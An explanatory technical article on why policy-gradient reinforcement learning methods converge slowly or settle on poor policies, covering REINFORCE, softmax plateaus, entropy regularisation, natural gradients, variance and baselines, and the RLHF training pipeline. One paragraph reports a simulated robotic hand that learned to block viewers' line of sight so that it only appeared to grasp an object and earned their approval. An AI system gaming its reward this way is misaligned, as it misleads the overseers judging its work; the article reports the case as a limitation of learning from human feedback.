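# Sample efficiency of policy-gradient methods: why they converge slowly and can settle on poor final policies

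## What policy-gradient methods do and how their efficiency is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward for the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make highly rewarded behaviour more probable. Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement learning methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly. They estimate which small change to the parameters would raise the average reward fastest, make that change, and repeat the process with fresh behaviour. Engineers use them to control robots, play strategy games and fine-tune language models.

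Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, presented REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, and reported that it was generally very slow even when it succeeded. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, wrote that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods that also estimate the expected return from each situation. But "slow" can mean that a method needs many updates, many trials or a lot of computation, and a run can end with a poor policy for very different reasons.

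### The objective and its gradient

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In noughts and crosses, the situation is the board, and the policy assigns a probability to each empty square. One complete game is a trajectory, and its return is the total reward, for example 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. With these rewards, a policy that wins 50% of its games, draws 30% and loses 20% has an expected return, written $J$, of 0.3.

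*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) defines a language model's trajectory as one response to one prompt. If the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the return is 1 for a response that ends in 408 and 0 for any other, then $J$ on that prompt is the probability of a correct answer. Training uses the average of $J$ over a large set of prompts.

Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable parameters, $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of trajectory $\tau$ and $R(\tau)$ for its return. Then

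$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

Differentiating this directly gives a sum over every possible game, or every possible text, which nobody can compute. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard way out in two moves. The first uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the sum into an average over trajectories that the policy itself produces:

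$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The second takes $\log p_\theta(\tau)$ apart. It is a sum of three kinds of term: the log-probability of the starting situation, the log-probabilities of the policy's own actions, and the log-probabilities of whatever the environment does in reply (the opponent's moves, in the game). Only the policy's own actions depend on $\theta$, so everything else has a gradient of zero and drops out:

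$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action taken at step $t$ in situation $s_t$. Everything inside the brackets is available once the game is over, without a model of the opponent.

Sutton and colleagues proved a form of the same result that sums over situations instead of trajectories, and which they named the policy gradient theorem:

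$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, Q(s,a),$$

where $d(s)$ measures how often the policy visits situation $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ there. The surprising part is a missing term. Changing the policy also changes which situations come up, and one would expect the derivative of $d(s)$ to appear. It does not. The proof follows the effect of a parameter change forward one step at a time, and each later effect turns up as a change of action probabilities in some later situation, where the sum already counts it.

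The policy's randomness lets the method compare actions. The policy sometimes opens in the centre and sometimes in a corner, and if the games that open in the centre return more on average, the estimate raises the probability of the centre. Since $\nabla \log \pi$ equals $\nabla \pi$ divided by $\pi$, the estimate weights each sampled action in inverse proportion to its probability, which corrects for the policy sampling more probable actions more often. But an action the policy does not sample contributes nothing to the estimate, however good the action is.

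### REINFORCE and the softmax formula

REINFORCE replaces the average by one trajectory or a small batch. After each trajectory it makes the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(R(\tau) - b\big)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

with $\alpha$ a step size and $b$ a baseline, a reference value that can reduce noise without altering the average gradient. Williams proved that, with the same step size for every parameter, the average update equals $\alpha \nabla J$. That is a guarantee about the average only. A single update may point almost anywhere, and he was explicit that his analysis did not settle where the algorithm ends up. He also noted that when one reward arrives at the end of an episode of many steps, the method spreads credit uniformly over all the actions in it, good and bad alike.

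The simplest case where one can see the whole gradient is the bandit, a problem with a single situation and a single action per trajectory. Suppose the policy is a softmax: every action $a$ has its own adjustable score $\theta(a)$, its logit, and

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\theta(b)}}.$$

Raising the logit of $a$ raises $\pi(a)$ at the rate $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$ and lowers every other $\pi(b)$ at the rate $\pi(a)\pi(b)$. Weighting these changes by the rewards $r$ and adding them up gives the formula that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, take as their starting point:

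$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(a)} = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - J\big).$$

The gradient with respect to an action's logit is the action's probability times its advantage, which is how much the action's expected return exceeds the policy's current average.

In the multiplication example, we can group all correct responses into one action with probability 0.1 and all wrong responses into another. The exact gradient on the logit of "correct" is then $0.1 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.09$. REINFORCE without a baseline estimates this gradient from sampled responses, and its estimates are right on average, though no single one equals 0.09. Nine times in ten it samples a wrong response, which earns zero reward and leaves the policy unchanged. One time in ten it samples a correct response, and the estimate is 0.9.

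With several situations, Mei and colleagues give the gradient on a logit as proportional to a product of three factors: how often the policy visits the situation, the probability of the action there, and its advantage. A small value of any one is enough to make the product small. An excellent action that the policy rarely takes, in a situation it rarely reaches, gets next to no push. (The formula presupposes a separate logit for every action in every situation. A language model computes its logits from shared weights, so a push on one response moves others too.)

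### The pipeline for training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback learns the reward from people's judgements, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the three-stage method that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models, and this method became the template for later work.

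First, contractors write demonstrations of good responses, and ordinary supervised learning trains the pretrained model to imitate them. Next, the contractors rank several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and these comparisons train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Training typically adjusts the scores so that the gap between two responses predicts which one a person would prefer. In the last stage a policy-gradient method fine-tunes the supervised model to score well with the reward model. The supervised model stays on as a fixed reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from it:

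$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\hat r$ the reward model's score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, hence the name KL penalty. The penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, according to *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a software framework for this kind of training. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can replace the reward model.

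A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a one-step problem, in which the prompt is the situation and the complete response is the action. This works because nothing outside the model happens between tokens. Each new token is added to the text, and the score arrives only at the end. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) uses a finer description, in which the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. Without discounting, both descriptions give the same policy gradient, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The equivalence ends when a model calls tools or converses over several turns, because text from outside the model then arrives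 in the middle of a trajectory.

Two refinements of REINFORCE matter most in practice. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), takes several gradient steps on each batch of trajectories and clips its objective to remove the incentive for large changes in an action's probability. PPO usually trains a second network, called a value function or critic, to estimate advantages, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

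Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each against the rest of the group. This comparison replaces the critic. Shen and colleagues note that training without a critic needs less memory.

### What "slow" can refer to

Theorists usually fix a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and measure the resources needed to reach a policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable, $J^*$. The definition of $J^*$ varies. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, take the maximum over all possible policies, including any that the network cannot represent, while other analyses compare only with the best policy the network can represent.

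Iteration complexity is the number of gradient steps a method needs to reach the performance threshold. Much of the theoretical work measures only this. Mei and colleagues assume the exact gradient at every step, as if each update used unlimited data. Huang and colleagues do the same in part of their work to separate the effect of the objective's shape from that of sampling noise. Larger batches only reduce sampling noise, so they will not speed up a method that is slow even with exact gradients.

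Sample complexity is the number of trajectories a method needs to reach a given level of performance. For a language model, each response is a trajectory. Suppose a model answers a hard problem correctly once in a thousand attempts and only correct answers earn a reward. It then needs a thousand responses, on average, to see its first success, and a batch of 64 contains no success about 94% of the time. REINFORCE without a baseline makes no change after such a batch. The number of responses also depends on the number of update steps, but the ratio between them varies with how often a method reuses each batch. A thousand steps with 512 fresh responses each use 512,000 responses, while a method that takes four steps per batch needs only 128,000 for the same number of steps. Steps on reused responses may not improve the policy as much as steps on fresh ones.

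Computation is not exactly proportional to either count. A response of 10,000 tokens takes fifty times as many token predictions as one of 200, and a critic or a reward model requires further computation. Wall-clock time also depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. A laboratory can generate a large batch on many chips at once, but it has to take gradient steps one after another, so a run with few steps and huge batches may finish sooner than one with many steps and small batches, even if it uses more computation.

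Human labels are the scarcest input, and policy-gradient methods use them least. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations and 33,000 for the reward model. The 31,000 prompts in the PPO stage had no human labels, since the reward model can score as many responses as the algorithm generates. Developers can also go back and collect new comparisons on the improved policy, as the InstructGPT team did to some extent. But when the reward model is fixed, sample inefficiency in a language model mostly means more computing, whereas for a robot that has to perform every trajectory with real motors, it means more time and wear.

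### What a "poor" final policy can be

A training curve that has gone flat below the best possible return looks much the same whatever flattened it, and the remedies differ.

The curve may have reached a true local optimum, where every small change to the parameters lowers the return although some distant setting would raise it. For example, suppose that in a two-move game, playing A twice returns 0.6, playing B twice returns 1, and playing one of each returns 0. If the policy must play A with the same probability $p$ on both moves, then $J = 0.6p^2 + (1-p)^2$. From any starting point above $p = 0.625$, gradient ascent with small steps on $p$ climbs to $p = 1$ and stays there, with a return of 0.6. More data or a more exact gradient would only make it reach that point more reliably. The convergence theorem that Sutton and colleagues proved does not rule this out, because it guarantees that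 the gradient tends to zero, which makes the limit a stationary point but not necessarily a good policy.

On a plateau the gradient is tiny but still points in a direction that improves the policy. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose rewards are 5, 4 and 4. If the policy chooses the best action 2% of the time and the others 48% and 50%, its expected return is 4.02, almost a full point below the maximum. Yet the gradient has a length of only about 0.024, because the formula weights each action by its probability and the best action is rarely chosen. The same paper proves that exact softmax gradient ascent on such a bandit eventually reaches the best action, so the policy has not converged, though an engineer could easily think it had. Huang and colleagues construct a problem on which convergence takes exponentially long.

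A policy can also stop exploring. Williams described a two-action special case of REINFORCE that always ends up choosing a single action with certainty. On average it moves towards the better action, but there is a nonzero probability that it settles on the worse one. He compared it to a random walk that drifts towards one of two trapdoors but can still fall through the other by chance. Under a softmax no probability ever reaches exactly zero, so this failure differs from a plateau only in degree. A nearly deterministic policy can still recover with exact gradients, but with a finite number of samples it may never again try the action it would need to learn from.

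Finally, a policy may be poor because the reward is wrong, even if the optimiser worked correctly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robotic hand that was meant to learn to grasp an object from the judgements of people watching a two-dimensional image. It learned instead to place itself between the viewers and the object, which looked like grasping and earned approval. Here $J$ is high but the behaviour is useless, and a more efficient policy-gradient method would have learned it sooner.

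## Slow progress even when the gradient is known exactly

Theorists can rule out sampling noise as the cause of slow training by assuming that every update uses the exact gradient. They also give the policy a separate logit for every action in every state, so that it can represent any behaviour. Under these assumptions, training can still be very slow, and on some problems it would take longer than anyone could run it.

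### The softmax gradient and the best action's probability

Take a bandit and write $a^*$ for its best action. The reward of $a^*$ is $J^*$, so the softmax formula gives the gradient on its logit as $\pi(a^*)\,(J^*-J)$, the action's probability times the gap to the best return. A vector is at least as long as any one of its components, hence

$$\|\nabla J\| \;\ge\; \pi(a^*)\,(J^*-J).$$

Mei and colleagues build their convergence proof on this lower bound on the gradient in terms of the gap, which is called a Łojasiewicz inequality. The factor in front of the gap is $\pi(a^*)$, which training can make small. If the factor were a fixed constant, the objective would satisfy gradient domination, meaning that a small gradient would guarantee a nearly optimal policy and gradient ascent could not stall far below the maximum.

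No proof could supply the missing constant, because the gradient can be arbitrarily small relative to the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible reward. Mei and colleagues' example with rewards 5, 4 and 4 shows this if the best action is made even rarer. Let the probabilities be $2\varepsilon$, $\tfrac12-2\varepsilon$ and $\tfrac12$, so that the gap is $1-2\varepsilon$. The gradient has components $2\varepsilon-4\varepsilon^2$, $-\varepsilon+4\varepsilon^2$ and $-\varepsilon$, and its length is at most $3\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the gap is 0.9998 while the gradient's length is at most 0.0003. The ratio of the gradient's length to the gap approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

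This flatness comes from the softmax rather than the task. The gradient of $J$ with respect to the probabilities themselves is the rewards 5, 4 and 4, however rare the best action is. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, survey methods that adjust the probabilities directly and then project the result back onto the set of valid probabilities. A form of gradient domination does hold for these methods. Liu, Li and Wei (2024), in *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that they converge linearly for any constant step size, which means that the error shrinks exponentially, by at least a constant factor per update. However, the projection requires extra computation at every update and fits poorly with neural networks, so the softmax remains the usual choice.

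### Two starts that look the same

Mei and colleagues followed the exact gradient in a problem with three actions, where A gives a reward of 1.0, B gives 0.9 and C gives 0.1. They started from two policies that both choose C 94% of the time. One chooses A 5% of the time and B 1%, and the other chooses A 1% and B 5%. Their expected rewards are 0.153 and 0.149, too close to tell apart on a training curve. With a step size of 2/5, the run that initially favoured A over B was close to the optimal policy after 100 updates. The run that favoured B first moved towards choosing B nearly always, and it needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from that policy.

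The two starting policies produce different gradients from the first step. At (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), the advantages of A, B and C are 0.851, 0.751 and −0.049. Multiplying these by the probabilities gives gradients of 0.0085, 0.0376 and −0.0461 on the three logits. A has the largest advantage, but the gradient on B's logit is more than four times as large as the one on A's because the policy plays B five times as often. At (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the gradients are 0.0424, 0.0075 and −0.0498, so A's logit increases fastest from the first step.

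In the bad run, A and B both gain probability at first at C's expense. After roughly 40 updates, B has about half of the total probability, while A has climbed only to about 3% and then begins to fall. By the time the policy is roughly (0.02, 0.87, 0.11), the expected reward is 0.814 and the gradients with respect to the three logits are 0.0037, 0.0748 and −0.0785. A's logit rises throughout the run because A's reward is always above the expected reward. But B's logit is rising twenty times as fast at this point, and the softmax makes the probabilities sum to one, so A's probability falls. It reaches its minimum, a little under 0.4%, after about 2,200 updates.

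The expected reward rises with every update, from 0.149 to about 0.89 in the first 150 updates and then slowly towards 0.90. However, about two thousand of the updates also make the policy less likely to choose the best action.

Oddly, it is the worst action that keeps B's logit rising. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call the mechanism self-trapping. As long as the policy sometimes plays C, the average reward can stay below 0.9, and B then has a positive advantage. When the policy plays B almost always, A's logit grows at a rate of about $0.1\,\pi(A)$ and B's at about $0.8\,\pi(C) - 0.1\,\pi(A)$. A grows faster only once it is at least four times as probable as C. In general the required ratio near this corner is

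$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(C)} \;\ge\; \frac{r(B)-r(C)}{2\,\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)},$$

so the trap gets larger as the second-best action gets closer to the best.

Even when C's probability is close to zero, A's probability grows slowly because it is still small. When A's probability is 0.4%, one update raises it by only about 0.03% of its current value, and this slow growth accounts for most of the remaining thousands of updates.

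### Convergence rates and the effect of entropy

Exact softmax gradient ascent does get to the best action in the end, and Mei and colleagues found out how fast. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 2/5, an update on a bandit raises $J$ by at least a fifth of the squared length of the gradient. Write $\delta$ for the gap and $c$ for the lowest probability that the best action has at any point of the run. By the inequality above, the squared length is at least $c^2\delta^2$, so each update closes the gap by at least $c^2\delta^2/5$. A quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own square falls like $1/t$, and the result is

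$$\delta_t \;\le\; \frac{5}{c^2\,t}.$$

At a given $t$, the size of the bound depends only on $c$. From a uniform start over $K$ actions, the best action's probability never drops below $1/K$, and the bound becomes $5K^2/t$, which is $45/t$ for three actions. In the bad run above, $c$ is below 0.004 and the bound is more than $300{,}000/t$. Having many actions can itself slow progress. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) proves that, in some problems whose objective is linear in the action probabilities, as expected reward is, softmax gradient ascent needs at least a number of updates proportional to the number of actions to leave a suboptimal region.

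Mei and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For step sizes up to 1 and large enough $t$, the gap on a bandit is at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between the best action and the next best. Both bounds shrink as $1/t$, but their constants differ greatly.

This late slowness has a different cause from the plateau. Near the optimum, the best action's probability is close to 1, and the wrong actions have become too rare to produce much gradient. With two actions that pay 1 and 0, let $q$ be the probability of the wrong one. The gradient on the logits is $\pm q(1-q)$, so $q$ falls at a rate of about $2q^2$. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.5% takes about as long as all the training that brought it down to 1%. Liu and colleagues proved that plain softmax gradient ascent converges sublinearly at best with any constant step size, however large. Adaptive step sizes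 can make convergence linear.

Another remedy is to change the objective. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus $\tau H(\pi)$ to the expected return, where $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$ is the policy's entropy and the temperature $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. Mei and colleagues proved that gradient ascent with exact gradients converges linearly on this objective. The bonus changes the lower bound on the gradient's length from a factor times the gap to a factor times the square root of the gap, which is a hundred times larger than the gap when the gap is 0.0001. The squared length is then at least proportional to the gap, so each update removes at least a fixed fraction of what remains.

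The bonus also weakens the trap by adding $-\tau\log\pi(a)$, which is large for rare actions, to each action's reward. At the corner policy (0.004, 0.995, 0.001) from the three-action problem, with a temperature of 0.1, the bonus raises A's advantage from 0.10 to 0.65 and turns B's from slightly positive to slightly negative. The bonus speeds up training here even though there is nothing to explore, since the exact gradient already takes every action's reward into account. Entropy regularisation therefore has a benefit beyond encouraging exploration, which is what people usually credit it with.

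Regularisation slightly changes the policy that training converges to. The regularised objective has its maximum at the softmax of $r/\tau$, which in this example plays A 73% of the time and B 27%, for an expected reward of 0.973. On any bandit, the loss in expected reward is at most $\tau$ times the logarithm of the number of actions, according to Cen and Chi. A lower temperature reduces this loss but weakens the guarantee on convergence speed. The exponent in Mei and colleagues' rate contains the lowest probability of any action during the run, which cannot exceed the lowest probability in the target policy. At a temperature of 0.1, the target policy plays C only 0.009% of the time. Even with the largest step size the theorem allows, the bound on the error then shrinks by a factor of $e$ only every 5,500 updates. Actual runs may converge much faster than this bound, but an exponential rate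 can still require many updates.

Mei and colleagues considered two ways to converge quickly without the bias. The first is to train with the bonus until the best action is the most probable, then switch the bonus off. Training with the bonus can take on the order of $e^{1/\tau}$ updates, and nobody knows in advance when to stop. The second is to lower the temperature gradually, but they had only partial proofs for this method.

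### A chain that takes exponential time

In a bandit, the consequences of an action are immediate. When they depend on later decisions, the policy can become less likely to choose a good action because it does not yet choose the later actions needed to benefit from it. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) used this effect to derive the strongest negative result for the exact gradient.

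Their setting discounts the future: a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times its value, with $\gamma$ below 1, so that rewards much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away hardly matter. For any $\gamma$ above 0.96 and a large enough number $S$ of situations, they constructed a problem on which softmax gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,S^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

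updates to bring the average gap down to 0.07, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The exponent is itself exponential in the horizon. No situation has more than three actions, the initial policy is uniform, and trajectories start equally often in every situation. Unvisited situations, a separate cause of failure, therefore play no part.

In simplified form, the problem is a long corridor. At each position the policy can stop and collect a reward of about 0.5, or move on with no immediate reward. A policy that always moves on reaches the end, where the right action earns a reward of about 1 and the wrong one about −1. At the main positions, the policy can also take another action that usually ends the trajectory with a reward of about 0.5 but has a small chance of skipping ahead.

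At the start of training, stopping for 0.5 is better than moving on, because the uniform policy picks randomly at the end of the corridor and averages zero there. The exact gradient therefore lowers the probability of moving on. The policy masters the positions near the end first, but at position $s$, counting from the end, the probability of moving on keeps falling until the policy has mostly mastered position $s-2$.

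How far it falls determines how long the recovery takes. Suppose the policy needs $T$ updates for position $s-2$. Leaving out constants, the logit of moving on at position $s$ has by then dropped to about $-\tfrac12\log T$ or lower. Later the logit of stopping comes down close to the same level. The gradients of a softmax sum to zero over the actions, so three logits that start at zero always sum to zero, and the gamble's logit must be at least about $\log T$. The probability of moving on is then at most about

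$$e^{-\frac12\log T-\log T} = T^{-1.5}.$$

The time to recover is inversely proportional to this probability, so position $s$ takes on the order of $T^{1.5}$ updates.

The number of updates needed is raised to the power of 1.5 again with every two positions further from the end. Ignoring constants, 1,000 updates at one position become about 32,000 two positions further back, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. This is consistent with the $1/t$ rate, which Mei and colleagues extended to problems with many situations, because their bound for those problems also divides by $c^2$, and $c$ becomes extremely small on the corridor.

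Li and colleagues proved that plain softmax gradient ascent has no polynomial convergence guarantee that covers every problem. They did not estimate how common the slow problems are. They chose the rewards along the chain carefully and kept the step size constant and below $(1-\gamma)^2/5$. Their proof also requires the number of situations to exceed a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$, and that power alone is about 244 million at $\gamma = 0.96$. Each position has its own logits, so nothing the policy learns at one position carries over to the next, whereas some of it might in a network with shared weights.

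The linear quadratic regulator is at the other extreme. In this standard control problem, a controller steers a linear system and aims to minimize a quadratic cost. Cen and Chi report that gradient domination holds for this problem with a factor that does not vanish, and that plain policy gradient with a suitable step size converges linearly from any initial controller with finite cost.

Most practical problems probably fall between these extremes. The corridor example is relevant mainly to problems where the reward arrives only after a long sequence of correct decisions and the agent has a tolerable way to stop early. The three-action example requires only that a fairly good action start out more probable than the best one. This must be common, so plateaus lasting thousands of updates are a more realistic worry than exponentially long ones.

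Training the later decisions first would avoid the corridor's problem. *Structure Matters* (2024) does this by combining policy gradient with dynamic programming, which solves a long problem as a series of short ones and reuses the solutions. With exact gradients and a uniform start at each stage, the number of gradient steps in a stage depends on the number of actions, the horizon, the starting distribution and the tolerance $\varepsilon$, with no factor for a vanishing probability. In its dependence on $\varepsilon$, the method is slower by a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ than the plain softmax gradient, which converges at a $1/t$ rate.

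### Natural policy gradient

A more direct remedy is to remove the action's probability from the update. Plain gradient ascent treats a one-unit change in any logit as equally large, even though changing a rare action's logit by that much hardly alters what the policy does. The natural policy gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the (pseudo)inverse of the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how strongly each change of parameters alters the distribution of actions.

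On a bandit one can see what this achieves. There $F$ has the entries $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$ on the diagonal and $-\pi(a)\pi(b)$ elsewhere. Multiplying the vector of advantages $A(a)$ by $F$ gives $\pi(a)A(a)$, because the advantages average to zero under the policy. That is the plain gradient. Undoing the multiplication leaves the advantages alone, and the update becomes

$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta\,A(a).$$

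With several situations the step is $\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}A(s,a)$, and the factor for how often the policy visits the situation has vanished too.

In the three-action problem with a step size of 2/5, each update now multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by $e^{0.04}$, whatever the current policy, because the two rewards differ by 0.1. From the bad start (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), A's probability reaches 99% after about 155 updates and never falls along the way.

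Cen and Chi give the general guarantee, due to Agarwal and colleagues. After $T$ updates from a uniform policy, with rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{\log |\mathcal A|}{\eta}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The number of situations does not appear. For three actions, a step size of 1 and $\gamma = 0.97$, the bound drops below 0.07 after about 16,000 updates. Liu and colleagues proved that convergence is in fact linear on any given problem for any constant step size. Its speed depends on how much worse the next-best action is, however, and across all problems, including those with nearly tied actions, the $1/T$ guarantee cannot improve in its dependence on $T$. Adding entropy regularisation removes this dependence as well. At the largest step size Cen and Chi's theorem allows, the bound on the regularised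 gap shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per update, with no term for the rarest action.

Mei and Osband leave the probability factor in place and attack the trap instead. Their method weights each action's term in the gradient by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the action's advantage times $-\log\pi(a)$. Rare actions with negative advantage get a weight near zero, so C can no longer prop up B. On the three-action problem their method escapes from the bad start much faster than plain gradient ascent. For the limiting version, which drops every term with a negative advantage, they bound the time to leave the region around a bad corner by

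$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon_0}\log\frac{\pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(A)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, $\Delta$ the difference in reward between A and B, and $\varepsilon_0$ the initial probability of playing anything other than B. Mei and Osband describe this as logarithmic in the probability ratio. But $\varepsilon_0$ stands in the denominator, so a start ten times closer to the corner still makes the bound at least ten times longer. The proof also relies on separate logits. With shared parameters they found a counterexample in which their method can come to rest at a suboptimal policy, although a small network trained to classify handwritten digits did recover from bad starts faster than with the plain gradient.

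The natural gradient's guarantee also assumes separate logits, and it requires the exact advantage of every action in every situation, including actions the policy almost never takes. In practice, those advantages have to be estimated from samples. The natural gradient removes the factor $\pi(a)$ from the update, but $\pi(a)$ is also how often the policy tries the action, so the rarest actions have the hardest advantages to estimate. With sampled advantages, the natural gradient can even commit permanently to a wrong action.

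## Noise in the gradient estimate

In practice, policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient from a batch of sampled trajectories, and the error in a single batch's estimate can be far larger than the gradient itself.

Much of the error arises because REINFORCE credits every action in a trajectory with the same return. After a win at noughts and crosses, it raises the probability of every move it made, even a blunder that the opponent happened to miss. It takes many games for the losses caused by the blunder to outweigh these lucky wins.

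An action's score also depends on chance events that come after it. The same opening move earns 1 if the opponent later makes an unrelated mistake and −1 if the policy does. If a language model writes 2,000 tokens of correct algebra and then makes an arithmetic mistake in the last line, a checker that grades only the final answer gives all of those tokens a score of zero.

### How variance grows with length and reward

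Let $z_t$ stand for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the gradient of the log-probability of the action at step $t$. For a trajectory of $H$ actions, REINFORCE without a baseline estimates the policy gradient as $\hat g = R\sum_{t=1}^{H} z_t$. In any situation, $z_t$ averages to zero over the policy's own choice of action:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

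It follows that for two different steps $t$ and $u$ the product $z_t \cdot z_u$ also averages to zero, because the later factor averages to zero whatever happened before it. The average squared length of the sum is therefore just the sum of the average squared lengths. If $C$ is an upper limit on each of these and the return never exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R^2\,\Big\|\sum_t z_t\Big\|^2\Big] \;\le\; R_{\max}^2\,C\,H.$$

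Language-model training with a single final score between 0 and 1 fits this case, and Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) proved in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that its variance grows at most linearly with the number of tokens. When rewards arrive at every step, the return itself grows with length. If each reward is at most $r_{\max}$, then $R_{\max}$ is $r_{\max}H$ and the bound becomes $r_{\max}^2\,C\,H^3$, so doubling the trajectory length can multiply the variance by eight.

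The variance can actually grow as fast as the cubic bound allows. If every step gives a reward of 1 whatever the policy does, no action is better than any other, so the true gradient is zero. But the return is always $H$, and if every $z_t$ has an average squared length of $C$, the variance of the estimate is exactly $CH^3$, which is a million times $C$ over 100 steps.

Doubling every reward doubles the gradient and quadruples the variance of its estimate, so the relative error stays the same. Adding a constant to every reward can increase the variance without changing the expected gradient, which makes the relative error larger.

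### Two actions with rewards of 101 and 100

Suppose a softmax policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the better action has a reward of 101 while the other has a reward of 100. The average reward is 100.5, so the gradient on the better action's logit is $0.5 \times (101 - 100.5) = 0.25$. REINFORCE estimates this gradient from sampled actions. A sample of the better action gives $101 \times 0.5 = 50.5$, and a sample of the worse one gives $100 \times (-0.5) = -50$. These average to 0.25, but each is about 200 times as large as the gradient in magnitude.

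A single sample has a standard deviation of 50.25, so the average of $n$ samples has a standard error of $50.25/\sqrt{n}$. Reducing the standard error to 0.025, a tenth of the gradient, requires $(50.25/0.025)^2 = 2{,}010^2$ samples, or about 4 million. With a batch of 512, the estimate has the correct sign only about 55% of the time.

If we subtract a baseline of 100.5 from every reward, the two possible estimates become $0.5 \times 0.5$ and $(-0.5) \times (-0.5)$. Both equal 0.25, so one sample of either action gives the exact gradient.

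| Baseline | Estimate from the better action | Estimate from the worse action | Samples for a standard error of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5 | −50 | 4,040,100 |
| 90 | 5.5 | −5 | 44,100 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 100.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The number of samples needed grows with the square of the baseline's distance from 100.5, so even a rough guess at the average reward removes most of the noise. The result in the last row is this good only because each action always gives the same reward. If the rewards varied randomly around 101 and 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the estimate would need about 40,000 samples even with the best baseline.

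### Reward-to-go and state-value baselines

An action cannot affect rewards that the policy has already collected, so reward-to-go replaces the full return in the term for step $t$ with $G_t$, the sum of the rewards from step $t$ onwards. The average gradient does not change, because the product of $z_t$ and any earlier reward averages to zero.

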